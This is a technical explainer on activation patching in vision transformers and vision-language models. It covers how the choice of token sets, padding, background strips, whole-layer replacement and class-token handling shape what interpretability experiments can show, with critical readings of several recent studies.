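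Padding usually increases the effects of both mean replacement and restoring. In mean replacement, it also removes evidence outside the object's footprint, and in restoring, it supplies more of the clean image. Restoring every token recovers the whole answer but doesn't show where the information is. A high score for a heavily padded object is therefore weaker evidence about the object than the same score without padding.

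A larger set of patches doesn't always have a larger effect. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) describes an image in which a small visible region was enough for a classifier to give the label "ladybug". Revealing 20 more pixels changed the label to a young newt. Added tokens can likewise support a competing label, so it's worth reporting the score at each set size, not only the largest.

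### Questions about two objects

The mug example asks about the relation between two objects, and the right set for that may differ from the right set for naming one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, applied mean replacement to photographs of two objects, a target and a reference. They asked for each object's bounding box and for the relation between the objects, such as "left of" or "behind". These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL when they replaced tokens of the target:

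| Tokens replaced | Share of image tokens | Target localisation | Relation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.5% | 96.1% |
| Target's interior | 2.2% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Whole target | 4.2% | 19.6% | 94.8% |
| Target and one ring | 6.7% | 2.6% | 89.7% |

The localisation results agree with those of Schaumlöffel and colleagues in a third model family. Replacing the interior alone caused no loss, replacing the whole object caused a loss of 65 points, and including one more ring of patches raised the loss to 82. Replacing the reference object gave almost the same pattern. When Liu and colleagues write that removing "object-interior evidence" sharply degrades localisation, they mean removing the whole mask. In their results for Qwen, removing only the interior had no harmful effect.

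The relation answers barely changed until the researchers added the ring, and even then accuracy fell by only 6.4 points, compared with 1.6 for the same number of random tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model uses a coarse layout of the scene and doesn't need exact object boundaries. That may be right, but they replaced only one object at a time. In a photograph framed around both objects, a plate on the right suggests that the mug is on the left, so the model could have inferred the answer from the remaining object. Replacing both objects in the same run would test this.

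LLaVA-7B answered only 25% of the four-way relation questions correctly before any replacement, which is chance level, so its results are uninformative here. For LLaVA-13B, which started at 40%, Liu and colleagues also stopped the text tokens from attending to object tokens at every layer, and relation accuracy fell towards chance. The object tokens therefore seem to matter for relations, even though replacing those of one object at the input had little effect.

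For a question about the mug and the plate, it would make sense to test the mug, the plate and both together. With the plate in columns 6 and 7, padding the mug by one ring of patches avoids the plate, but padding it by two rings includes half of the plate.

### Searching from coarse to fine

Testing every position separately takes a lot of compute. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that each combination of layer and position needs its own forward pass. A vision transformer with 196 patches and 12 layers needs 196 × 12 = 2,352 runs per image pair, or 4,704 to test both restoring and disrupting. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 576 image tokens and 32 language-model layers, so it needs 18,432 runs in one direction.

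A replacement leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so their outputs can be reused. A replacement before layer 1 requires running all 12 layers again, but one before layer 12 requires running only the last. The 2,352 runs therefore take as much computation as 1,274 full ones, which is still a lot for a search in which most single patches will probably show no effect.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends starting with large units and moving to smaller ones. For the mug, the search could go as follows:

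1. Replace the activations of the mug's footprint, with and without one ring, at four layers spread across the network. Do this in both directions, which takes 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 runs.
2. Choose the two layers with the largest effects. Divide the whole grid into 4 by 4 blocks and replace one block at a time, again in both directions. This takes 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 runs.
3. Split the three blocks with the largest effects into quarters, and then the three strongest quarters into single positions. This takes at most 24 runs per layer and direction, or 96 in total.
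4. Take the smallest set with a clear effect and replace it at all 12 layers in both directions, which takes 24 runs.

The total is 200 runs, about 4% of the full search in both directions. The researcher can then keep the set unchanged and test it on new image pairs.

The second and third steps adapt a method for very large images from *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026). The method replaces regions of pixels with coarse averages and splits a region into quarters if its effect exceeds a set fraction of the largest effect. A search that splits at most k regions at each level needs at most 17 + 4k runs for the first split and 4k for each further split. On microscope slides with billions of pixels, the full method needed a median of 176 runs.

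A rule that picks the region with the largest effect will always pick one, even if all the differences are noise. It's better to also require a minimum effect, for example one clearly larger than that of random sets of the same size. Large negative effects should count too, since a region may support the wrong answer.

Danese and colleagues also warn that redundant evidence can make an important region look unimportant, so the search never splits it. Working in both directions helps, and so does testing the whole object first. If the object has a clear effect but none of its parts does, the search should stop at the object, because going further would only produce a map of small, unreliable numbers.

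Block boundaries can create the same problem. A 14-column grid doesn't divide evenly into four, so the blocks might be 4, 3, 4 and 3 columns wide. The first boundary would then fall between columns 3 and 4 and cut the mug in half. Using block sizes of 3, 4, 3 and 4 for both rows and columns keeps the mug in one block, although that block also contains half of the plate.

The score for a single position depends on what surrounds it. Yang and colleagues measured a token's effect in two stages, first on the output for its own 3 by 3 block and then through the block's effect on the output for the full image. One token in a picture of soup raised the model's confidence in "Soup" by 3.48 for the block and by 0.30 for the full image. A position can therefore be the most informative one in its block and still have little effect on the final answer.

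Attribution patching is a faster way to screen positions before patching them. It estimates a replacement's effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output, so a few forward and backward passes cover every position. The estimate is linear, so it can miss thresholds. In the earlier example of four patches that contribute equally, restoring the first one closes 10.5% of the probability gap, but the estimate from the gradient in the corrupted run is only 3.7%. The estimate would be exact if the effect were measured in logits.

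Results from Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that gradient rankings can also miss redundancy. They ranked tokens in LLaVA-7B using integrated gradients, a related method that combines gradients along a path of inputs. Replacing the top 4% lowered localisation by 13.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for the interior, which made up 3% of the tokens. At 8%, however, replacing the top-ranked tokens lowered it by 19.5 points, while replacing the object's own tokens lowered it by 29.4. Gradients can help to choose which patches to test, but they don't replace testing the whole object.

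For a classifier, the method of Izadi and colleagues also produces a detailed map with little compute. It gives each patch its own class token, which attends to the copied vectors in that patch's window and to blank vectors everywhere else. After two passes record the source and blank activations, one more pass can score all the windows. This works because only the class tokens change, while the patch tokens keep their recorded values. Ordinary activation patching at a single layer changes the patch tokens in every later layer, so each position still needs its own run.

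## When to go beyond the object: background, all image tokens and whole layers

Replacing an object's patches and a margin around them can still miss relevant information. Background tokens far from the object can contain information about its location, and in a vision-language model the question's text tokens gradually pick up information from the image. Replacing more tokens captures this information but makes it harder to tell which tokens held it.

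### Swapping objects with and without their background

Cui and colleagues compared the two options using images of three objects in a row, such as a red, a green and a blue square. The model had to name the colour of the square to the left of the green one. Qwen2-VL-7B converts each image into a 12 by 12 grid of image tokens. Each square covers 2 by 2 tokens, with a gap of two tokens between neighbours.

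In the source image, the red and blue squares have swapped places. Using object matching, the researchers copied the red square's tokens from the right of the source image onto the red square on the left of the recipient, and the blue square's tokens from left to right. Each colour stays where it was, but its vectors come from the other end of the row. If the model relies on the order information in those vectors, its answer should change from red to blue.

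Across 100 image pairs, swapping the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the answer at any layer unless the researchers also swapped the strip of image around each square. With the strips included, the swap worked at the language model's input and in its residual stream up to about layer 24 of 28. By then, the last text token contained what the model needed to answer. Replacing that token's activations had no effect up to layer 19, transferred the chosen square's place in the row in layers 20 to 22, and transferred its colour from layer 23 onwards.

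Each strip is four columns wide, so if the strips run the full height of the image, the two together contain 96 of the 144 image tokens, while the two squares contain eight. The background might contain the order, or replacing two thirds of the image might be enough to outweigh the rest. The Gemma 3 results are some evidence against the second explanation. There, the strips were no wider than the squares and covered about 38% of the tokens, yet swapping them still changed the answer for horizontal rows. But for vertical rows, swapping them at the encoder's output had no effect. Swapping the strips without the squares, or replacing 96 tokens chosen at random, would be a better control.

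The classifiers that Cui and colleagues trained on the squares' tokens suggest that bare background contains the order of the squares because background tokens encode their own columns. In Gemma 3, they tested a classifier on background tokens before the first attention layer, when these tokens can't contain anything about the squares. For tokens in the same columns as a square, it gave that square's position an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.20 for tokens elsewhere. It must have been detecting the tokens' own columns from their position embeddings. In Qwen2-VL, which uses rotary encoding, the same pattern took five to ten layers to develop.

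So at least some of the "ordering information" in the background may just be coordinates. Swapping only the squares would then create a contradiction, because the red square's vectors would indicate that it is on the right while everything around it would indicate that it is on the left. Swapping the strips would remove most of this contradiction. This would explain the results even if the background tokens contained no information about the squares.

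For a question about whether a mug is to the left or right of a plate, it therefore makes sense to test the full columns through each object as well as the object alone. In the 14 by 14 grid, this enlarges the mug's set from four patch tokens to 28. The strips can also be diagonal. When the three squares lay on a diagonal, Cui and colleagues swapped diagonal bands, which changed the answer up to about layer 20.

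Another approach is to change every image token, which avoids choosing positions. Cui and colleagues took the direction d that a classifier had learned for each position and added all these directions by replacing every image token v with v + αd. In photographs where Qwen2-VL-2B had answered incorrectly about two objects, this corrected 54.5% of the errors, compared with 13.1% for random directions. For Gemma 3, the figures were 40.2% and 9.6%.

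These are upper bounds, because the researchers chose the best strength α for each photograph separately. When they chose α using other photographs, the learned directions corrected 32–38% of Qwen's errors and 22–29% of Gemma's, compared with 16–19% and 0–17% for random directions. Each of these tests used only 21 to 41 photographs. The results suggest that the signal matters in natural images too, but they don't show which tokens contain it, because the researchers added the directions to both the objects and the background.

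### A backup signal in the objects' own tokens

The squares' tokens might contain no usable information about order, or a stronger signal elsewhere might override it. To find out which, Cui and colleagues first removed the order information from the vision output as described earlier, using tokens of objects shown alone in the centre and background tokens from a blank image. They then swapped only the squares' tokens again. This time the answer changed, but only for swaps in layers 11 to 20 of the language model.

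The reasoning has three steps:

1. At the language model's input, the red square's tokens are now identical in the two runs, because both come from the same kind of image with one red square in the centre. Swapping them changes nothing.
2. By layer 11, swapping them changes the answer, so they must have become different. The vision encoder can't be responsible. The language model must have worked out the order from the slots that the squares occupy and added it to their tokens.
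3. After layer 20, the swap stops working, presumably because the last text token has already collected the information.

A further test suggests that this isn't just a remnant of the vision signal. Cui and colleagues moved the row within the image so that a square's absolute position and its rank in the row implied different answers. Swapping strips of the normal vision output gave both answers substantial probability. Swapping the language model's own signal, with the vision signal removed, supported almost only the answer based on rank.

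"Backup" is a reasonable name for this because it has little influence when the vision signal is present. Removing the vision signal lowered the model's accuracy, and the swap used only image pairs that the model still answered correctly without it, so the result describes the cases in which the backup works.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the model uses this signal in an ordinary run. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* illustrates the difference between what a model can use and what it does use. When Qwen3-VL-4B names an object, replacing activations shows that it normally reads the answer from the image tokens. Yet blocking the last token's attention to all image tokens at every layer didn't reduce the model's accuracy. The information could still reach the last token through the question's text tokens.

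Pixtral-12B may always rely on the language model's signal. Strip swaps changed its answers only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers in which object swaps worked after the vision signal was gone. Cui and colleagues conclude that Pixtral's language model computes the order itself. But swapping only the objects still failed when the vision output was intact. If the signal does come from the language model, the background tokens probably contain part of it too, and blanking the background may have concentrated it in the objects.

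### Why the right set grows with depth

The attention patterns that Lepori and colleagues measured help explain why a set of tokens that works in one layer can fail a few layers later. They studied vision transformers that judged whether two objects were the same, and calculated how much attention went from each object's tokens to that same object, the other object and the background. For each layer, they reported the attention head with the largest share of each kind.

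In the 12-layer CLIP model, attention within an object peaked at layer 3 and attention between the two objects at layer 6. After that, nearly all the attention from object tokens went to the background. The background was white with some added noise, so its tokens had little information of their own. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the model was using some of them like register tokens, to store information about the objects. That is plausible, but attention moves information towards the token that attends, so the pattern directly shows only that object tokens were reading from the background. It is indirect evidence that the background tokens had stored information about the objects.

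Lepori and colleagues' interventions fit this sequence. Transferring a colour or shape through an object's own tokens worked only in the early layers, as described above. In the task with two pairs of objects, they trained a classifier to read "same" or "different" from the tokens of one pair, then added the direction for the opposite judgement to those tokens. At layer 5, this reliably made the model treat the pair as having the other relation. In deeper layers it rarely worked, even though the classifier could still read the judgement from those tokens almost perfectly.

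So a single object was a suitable set of patches to replace around layer 3, and a pair of objects was suitable at layer 5. In deeper layers, even the pair wasn't enough. The exact layers will differ in other models, and some models have no such stages. Models that started from DINO or from MAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images, mixed local and global attention throughout.

Tartaglini and colleagues copied activations from one scatter plot to another at every layer of the vision encoder in LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3. They did this for three sets of tokens: those containing data points in either plot, all the others including the class token, and the full layer. The plots had up to 16 coloured shapes as data points, and the models had to count the points, give a point's coordinates, estimate a distance, find an extreme value or find the average position.

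Replacing the data-point tokens at layer 0, which amounts to swapping the images, produced the source plot's answer 100% of the time in every model and task. In deeper layers, replacing these tokens became less effective, while replacing the other tokens stayed about as effective or became more effective. Replacing the full layer worked better than replacing either subset.

Tartaglini and colleagues take this last result as evidence that the two groups of tokens interact, but competition between the groups could also produce it. Suppose each group contains the complete answer and the model uses whichever is stronger. If the data points are stronger in 60% of pairs, replacing them succeeds 60% of the time, replacing the other tokens succeeds 40% of the time, and replacing everything always succeeds, even though no pair requires replacing both groups. It is more informative to report the share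 of pairs in which replacing the full layer succeeds but replacing neither group alone does.

### When image tokens aren't enough

In the language model, the tokens worth replacing can extend beyond the image tokens. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* examined cases where an image conflicts with what a model expects, such as a blue banana. The experiment copied activations from a run on the normal yellow banana into a run on the blue one and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow". It covered 100 image pairs in each of nine models.

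The study made the replacement at one layer per model and used the crossover point to choose that layer. The crossover point is the first layer where "blue" scores higher than "yellow" and stays higher. The study computed these scores directly from the last token's state at each layer, with one score for each possible answer.

Replacing only the last text token changed 0–1% of answers. Replacing all the text tokens changed 0–2%, and replacing every position changed 60–84%. The effect of replacing only the image tokens varied:

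| Model | Average crossover depth | Changed by all positions | Changed by image tokens | Share of effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 82% | 83% | 101% |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| LLaVA-Next | 40% | 60% | 58% | 97% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 78% | 77% | 99% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 73% | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 84% | 84% | 100% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 68% | 67% | 99% |
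| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 63% | 51% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 82% | 57% | 70% |

We can learn little about the chosen layer from the figures for all positions. Once every position has the yellow banana's activations, the rest of the run is the same as the yellow banana's run, so the result should be about the same at any layer. It mainly measures how often a model answers "blue" for one image and "yellow" for the other. The share of the effect that remains when only the image tokens are replaced is more informative, because the text tokens still contain whatever they have picked up from the blue banana.

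*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* attributes the low shares in InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B to their architecture, and suggests that the problem disappears in larger models. Depth explains the results at least as well. These two models have the latest crossovers of the nine, so more visual information may already have reached their text tokens by the time of the replacement. Their larger versions have earlier crossovers. Comparing all the models at the same relative depth would help separate the two explanations.

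The study also concludes that text tokens provide no causal information, which is too strong for Qwen2-VL-7B. Replacing its text tokens alone changed no answers, but replacing them together with the image tokens changed the answer for 82% of the image pairs, compared with 57% for the image tokens alone.

Replacing the last token can work in vision-language models, despite its failure here. In tests by Cui and colleagues, it began to change Qwen2-VL-7B's answers at layer 20, but the examples in the banana study use layer 18 for the same model.

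The effect of replacing all the tokens of one kind also depends on the type of question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* replaced either all the image tokens or all the question's text tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B, one layer at a time. When the model had to name an object, replacing the image tokens had a strong effect throughout the network, while replacing the text tokens had none. For questions about how two objects were arranged, replacing the image tokens had an effect only until the information moved to the text tokens in the intermediate layers.

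The study then replaced the text tokens at every layer at once, so that the image and the text supported different answers. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that the text tokens supported.

| Question | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0% | 3% |
| Where is it relative to another object? | 98% | 91% |
| Where is it in the image? | 0% | 90% |

The wording of the prompt can change which tokens matter for naming objects. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the text tokens began to matter too.

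The question about the mug and the plate also concerns how two objects are arranged, so the text tokens are probably the ones to replace in the later layers. For the coloured squares, however, image tokens still mattered up to about layer 24. This may be because the model had to report a colour, even though it needed a spatial relation to find the right square.

### What whole-layer replacement can show

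Whole-layer replacement changes every token at a layer, but what the result shows depends on which activations the researcher replaces. The simplest case is replacing the full residual stream. If h is the set of all vectors after layer ℓ and g is the function computed by all later layers, the output is g(h). Replacing h with the source run's vectors gives g(h_source), which is exactly the source run's output. The recovery score is therefore 1 at every layer, regardless of the layer's importance, so this replacement is useful for checking the code but not for learning about the model.

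The check requires all the tokens, including the class and register tokens in a vision encoder and the text tokens in a language model. It also requires that later parts of the network receive nothing else from the recipient run. LLaMA-3.2 doesn't meet this condition. Tartaglini and colleagues describe how its language model receives a combination of features from six points in the vision encoder: the 4th, 8th, 16th, 24th, 31st and final layers. Replacing a whole encoder layer changes only the features from that layer onwards:

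| Encoder layer replaced | Feature sets from the source image | Feature sets from the recipient image |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 6 | 0 |
| 5–8 | 5 | 1 |
| 9–16 | 4 | 2 |
| 17–24 | 3 | 3 |
| 25–31 | 2 | 4 |
| 32 to final | 1 | 5 |

This is a likely reason why full-layer swaps fall short of 100% in this model, although Tartaglini and colleagues don't offer it as an explanation. A swap at layer 20 leaves half the feature sets describing the old scatter plot. To test this, the researcher could replace the activations at all six points in the same run, which should reproduce the source answer.

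The other two models use only the encoder's final layer, so a shortfall in either would need a different explanation. In InternVL3, researchers can check whether the replacement covers every view of the image, because the encoder also processes four higher-resolution crops.

Qwen3-VL has a similar problem on the language-model side. In the 8B version, Cui and colleagues found that swapping the strips at the language model's input had no effect, but swapping them from layer 1 onwards changed the answer. They think DeepStack's later entry points explain this. In the same model, Du and colleagues found that the input alone carried the decisive information about an object's colour. Whether replacing the input is enough can therefore depend on the property being studied.

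A more informative kind of whole-layer replacement changes the output of just one component. Each layer adds an attention output a and an MLP output m to the residual stream:

h_new = h_old + a + m

If the researcher replaces a for every token and recomputes m, h_old still comes from the recipient run. The result depends on what this attention step contributes, so it can differ between layers. In the earlier example, the clean image gives "left" a lead of 4.0 and the corrupted image gives −2.0. If replacing the attention output at layer 5 raises the lead to −0.5, the recovery score is 1.5/6.0 = 0.25. Replacing the full residual stream at the same layer would score 1.

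This method can identify which depth and type of component matter, but not which position, because it changes every token. Scores from different layers also overlap and don't have to add up to 1, because replacing an early attention output changes what later components compute.

*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* restored one attention or MLP output at a time in the vision encoders of three models answering questions about photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects. Each restoration recovered at most about half of the lost performance, with one exception in Ovis2, and the best location differed between models.

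The same study also restored randomly chosen positions at the last encoder block. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, recovering half of what was lost to noise took about a third of the patches. Much smaller sets work for objects because an edit to a mug, for example, changes only a few patches. When two images differ everywhere, as they do with noise, restoring only one region leaves most of the damage in place.

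Once a component shows a clear effect, the researcher can replace its output at the same layer for fewer tokens, first the full columns through the object, then the padded object, then the object alone. If the score falls sharply at one of these steps, the tokens just dropped from the replacement probably mattered, provided that dropping the same number of random tokens has a smaller effect.

Copying a component's output for every token works best with edits that leave objects in place. If the mug has moved from columns 3 and 4 to columns 9 and 10, copying adds an update computed for the mug to tokens that represent bare table, and an update computed for the table to the recipient's mug. Replacing the full residual stream avoids this mismatch because no recipient vectors remain, but it only reproduces the source run.

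## Handling the class token

Whole-layer replacement always includes the class token (often called the CLS token). When replacing a smaller set of positions, such as the mug's footprint, the researcher has to decide whether to replace the class token too. This choice matters most for image classifiers, because many of them compute their prediction from the class token alone.

### What the architecture forces

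Suppose a vision transformer has 12 layers and its classifier uses only the class token from the last one. No information moves between tokens after the attention step in layer 12, so replacing patch tokens after that step has no effect on the classifier's output. Replacing the class token there with the one from the source run reproduces the source run's output.

The reverse is true at the input. The class token starts from the same learned vector for every image, so replacing it before layer 1 changes nothing, while replacing all the patch tokens amounts to swapping the images. This fixes four recovery scores in advance:

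| Tokens replaced | Before layer 1 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All patch tokens | 1 | 0 |
| Class token | 0 | 1 |

It is therefore not a finding that the effect of the patch tokens falls with depth while the effect of the class token rises. The depth at which this happens can be a finding, and so can a layer where neither group alone restores the answer.

In one of Huang and Chang's tests, the clean image had four objects and the corrupted image had only one of them, a rectangle. Restoring the rectangle's token raised the count from 1 to 2 at layers 6–8 (counting from zero) but had no effect at layers 9–11. If they replaced the layers' outputs, only the result at layer 11 was inevitable.

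### How evidence reaches the class token

Huang and Chang also trained classifiers to read the count from individual tokens. By the middle layers, the classifiers could read it from the class token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the class token changed the answer only in the final layers. They tentatively suggest that attention is still adding information to the class token in the middle layers. If so, a clean class token restored at that depth would then absorb corrupted information from the patch tokens.

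*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) trained classifiers on each layer of a CLIP model and found that the class token contained less information about the image's category than an average ordinary patch token in the middle layers, but more in the final layers. Attention between patches may matter little by then. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) blocked it in the last few layers of a vision transformer, leaving only attention between the patches and the class token, and accuracy hardly fell.

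As with dilution between patches, replacing the mug's patch tokens late doesn't remove what the class token has already taken from them.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how long a region keeps control of the answer. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and classifiers tend to use the background as a shortcut. Wang and Lu replaced the background's patch tokens with those from a run where the same bird had the opposite background. They calculated what share of the background's effect on the answer this removed, and considered control lost once that share stayed at or below 20% for three layers in a row.

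What Wang and Lu call "evidence lock-in" happened at a median of 57% of the network's depth in a 12-layer vision transformer, or around layer 7. On UrbanCars, where the shortcuts are the background and a second object, the median was 62%. Wang and Lu never replaced the class token, so on Waterbirds the remaining influence of the old background must have come from the bird's tokens, the class token or both, and the experiment can't separate them.

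The class token is an obvious possible cause, but similar results can occur without one. Wang and Lu found medians of 61% and 66% in ResNet-50, a convolutional network that averages over positions at the end. In that network, the old background's influence must have spread to other positions in the image. Enlarging the replaced region delayed the loss of control but didn't prevent it. The vision transformer still needs a test that replaces the region and the class token together.

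### Models that read the patch tokens

Some models don't use the class token for their output. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the final patch tokens worked about as well, provided the learning rate was adjusted. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't reveal its readout, and the researcher has to check the code. These are the forced effects after the last layer that the readout uses:

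| Readout | Replacing all patch tokens | Replacing the class token |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | no effect | full effect |
| Average of the patch tokens | full effect | no effect |
| Attention pooling over the patch tokens | full effect | no effect |
| Patch tokens passed to a language model | full effect, if no earlier layer also feeds it | no effect |

Late replacements of a region are informative in a model that uses average pooling. If a linear classifier directly follows the average, each patch token contributes separately to the logits, and the recovery scores of all the patches add up to exactly 1. Restoring the mug's four tokens then scores 1 if the evidence is still entirely in them, and 4/196, or about 2%, if it has spread evenly over all 196 patch tokens. In a model that classifies from the class token, the same replacement scores 0 in both cases.

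However, when a model is trained with average pooling instead of a class token, the footprint may be a poorer guide to where the information is. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* compared tokens with the input patches at different positions and found that tokens in the higher layers of such models corresponded less clearly to their own place in the image.

Attention pooling uses a learned query to take a weighted average of the patch tokens. Replacing one token can change its weight, and since the weights sum to 1, the weights of the other tokens change too. The scores of single patches therefore don't have to add up to 1.

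In vision-language models, the projector often uses only patch tokens. LLaVA-1.5, for example, has one image token per patch and none for the class token. In such a model, the class token can affect the answer only if patch tokens attend to it inside the encoder. Replacing it at the encoder's input or at the layer the projector uses has no effect, but replacing it between those points may. If the projector takes its input from a layer before the last, replacing any token in later encoder layers also has no effect.

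### Recomputing, freezing or replacing it

The simplest choice is to replace only the region's patch tokens and let the later layers recompute the class token. This measures what the region can still contribute from that layer onwards, but misses information from the region that earlier layers have already passed to the class token. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses this approach to edit a feature of the final class token. It changes selected patch tokens in the second-to-last layer rather than the class token itself, because editing the class token directly wouldn't correspond to a change in the image.

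Freezing the class token means overwriting it with the recipient run's value at each layer the freeze covers. If the classifier reads the class token and the freeze lasts through the final layer, the score is 0 by construction. Ending the freeze earlier measures how much the patch tokens can still affect the output after that point.

When a model computes its output from patch tokens, the class token can stay frozen throughout. This prevents the replaced region from affecting other patches through the class token. Comparing the result with a run in which the class token is recomputed as usual shows how much that route matters.

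The evidence that the class token passes information between distant patches is mixed. *FlowCut* (2025) infers that it does from attention patterns, because early patch tokens attend mainly to their neighbours and the class token. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) removed the attention between patch tokens and the class token, and the patch tokens still developed equally clear information about the image's category. This experiment is stronger evidence than attention patterns, but it covers only category information. A relation such as "left of" might depend more on the class token.

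The third choice is to replace the class token together with the region. This adds the evidence already present in the class token, but the source class token summarises the whole source image, so if the two images also differ in their backgrounds, replacing it transfers background information too. An in-place edit largely avoids this problem. Comparing the result with that of replacing the class token alone shows how much the region adds.

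For example, suppose an edit turns the mug into a bowl in the same place. The classifier's lead for "mug" over "bowl" is 4.0 on the clean image and −2.0 on the edited one. The evidence for the mug reaches the class token as follows, and the contributions simply add up:

| Layers | From the mug's tokens | From other patch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 50% from both sources combined | included in the 50% |
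| 9–10 | 20% | 10% |
| 11–12 | 10% | 10% |

The other patch tokens contribute because they picked up information about the mug in earlier layers. Restoring clean activations after layer 8 then gives these results:

| Tokens restored | Class token in later layers | Lead | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | recomputed | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mug | frozen through layer 10, then recomputed | −1.4 | 0.1 |
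| Mug | frozen through layer 12 | −2.0 | 0 (forced) |
| All patch tokens | recomputed | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Class token | recomputed | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mug and class token | recomputed | 2.8 | 0.8 |

A researcher who tried only the first option might conclude that the mug's patches explain 30% of the answer, even though the images differ only in the mug. Other patch tokens account for the missing 0.2 in the last row.

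In a real model, the contributions won't simply add up, partly because the class token's current state affects which patches it attends to. Vaidvanathan and colleagues split the total effect of changing the input into three parts: the effect of restoring one component, the effect of restoring everything that bypasses it, and an interaction. The same split works for a region at one layer, where the class token is part of the bypass. Expressed as recovery scores, the three parts add up to 1. If restoring the mug scores 0.3 and restoring everything else scores 0.9, the interaction is −0.2, which suggests that the two sets of tokens contain some of the same evidence.

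Whichever option the researcher chooses, the class token's slot should receive only class-token vectors. In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) found that class and patch tokens increasingly use different dimensions with depth, even though they pass through the same layers. The normalisation before each attention step separates them further, pushing their average similarity close to zero or below. Computing a separate average for the class token therefore makes sense for mean replacement.

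### What supplies the last layer's output

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, use the term "patch integration assumption" for a specific form of the idea that the class token summarises the patches. Under this assumption, the final class output is essentially an average of patch features weighted by the class token's attention. If this is true, a map of that attention shows which parts of the image the model used.

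Lappe and Giese tested it on four DINOv2 models with register tokens, which have 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters. They split what the class token receives in the last attention step into two parts:

class output = Σ aᵢvᵢ over the patch tokens + Σ aⱼvⱼ over the register tokens

Here, a is the attention weight and v is the vector that a token supplies. In the two smaller models, most of the attention went to patch tokens. More went to the registers in the two larger models, and in the largest the split varied widely between images.

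Attention weights alone don't settle the question, because a token with a large weight can supply a short vector or redundant information. Lappe and Giese therefore set the attention to one type of token to zero, computed the output from the other, and compared it with the full output. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of features give the same pattern of similarities between images. For feature matrices X and Y, with one row per image and each column centred on its mean,

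CKA = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) × tr(YYᵀYYᵀ))

A value of 1 means the patterns match perfectly. The patch-based output matched the full output almost perfectly in the two smaller models, but the match deteriorated as the models grew. In the largest model, the register-based output was closer to the full output than the patch-based output was. Results were similar on the COCO and ImageNet image datasets.

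Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output, using one image for each of 1,000 categories, and tested it on the patch-based output. It did poorly in the two larger models. They conclude that the class token doesn't get category information from the patches in the last layer. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the patch-based output could contain the category in a form that a classifier trained on the full output can't detect. Training a second classifier on the patch-based output would test this.

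For one image in the largest model, the cosine similarity between the patch part and the full output was −0.0092, so the two were almost perpendicular. The image's attention map looked clean but reflected the output poorly. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is not this large for all images.

The patches can contribute to the output even when the cosine between the patch part and the output is near zero. For example, if the patch part is (1, 0) and the register part is (−1, 3), their sum is (0, 3). The cosine is zero, yet removing the patch part would turn the output by 18 degrees. If the patch part were (0.1, 0) and the register part (0, 3), the cosine would be 0.03, and removing the patch part would turn the output by only 2 degrees. The lengths of the two parts would distinguish these cases.

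The registers could dominate the output without containing much about the image. In the largest model, the register token with the longest vector looked nearly the same for every image (average cosine similarity 0.9989). But a few extreme dimensions caused most of this similarity, and the normalisation before attention shrinks them. Lappe and Giese therefore argue that the registers can still supply image-specific information, which is consistent with the CKA results. Replacing the register tokens would test this more directly.

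### The class token's previous state

The split into patches and registers leaves out another source, the class token's own previous state, which the residual (or skip) connection carries forward. Lappe and Giese studied this separately, in the original DINOv2 models without registers:

new class token = attention output + previous class token

In the three smaller models, the patches' contribution and the previous state were both substantial in length, but in the largest model the previous state was much longer. The largest model's class token also approached its final value gradually and was already very similar to it one layer before the end, while in the smaller models it changed sharply in the last layer.

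Length is only a rough proxy for influence, since a few extreme dimensions can make a vector long. The CKA comparison is better evidence, and in the larger models the patch contribution again did not reproduce the pattern of the full output. So a model's final class output can become disconnected from its final patch tokens even without registers.

This suggests that using activation patching to replace every patch token just before the last layer would have little effect in the largest model, because the class token is nearly finished by then. Lappe and Giese didn't copy activations between images, so this prediction is untested. They attribute the disconnect to excess capacity in large models, but testing four sizes of one model family can't rule out other causes. They also recommend building models without registers or a class token in the hidden layers, although they haven't tested whether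 this would reduce performance.

### What last-layer attention leaves out

All the information about an image enters through its patch tokens. If the last layer takes little from them, the information must have moved earlier, to the registers, the class token or both. The last attention map doesn't show which patches that information came from. A mug could determine the answer yet receive almost no attention in the last layer, because the information about it left its patches at layer 5.

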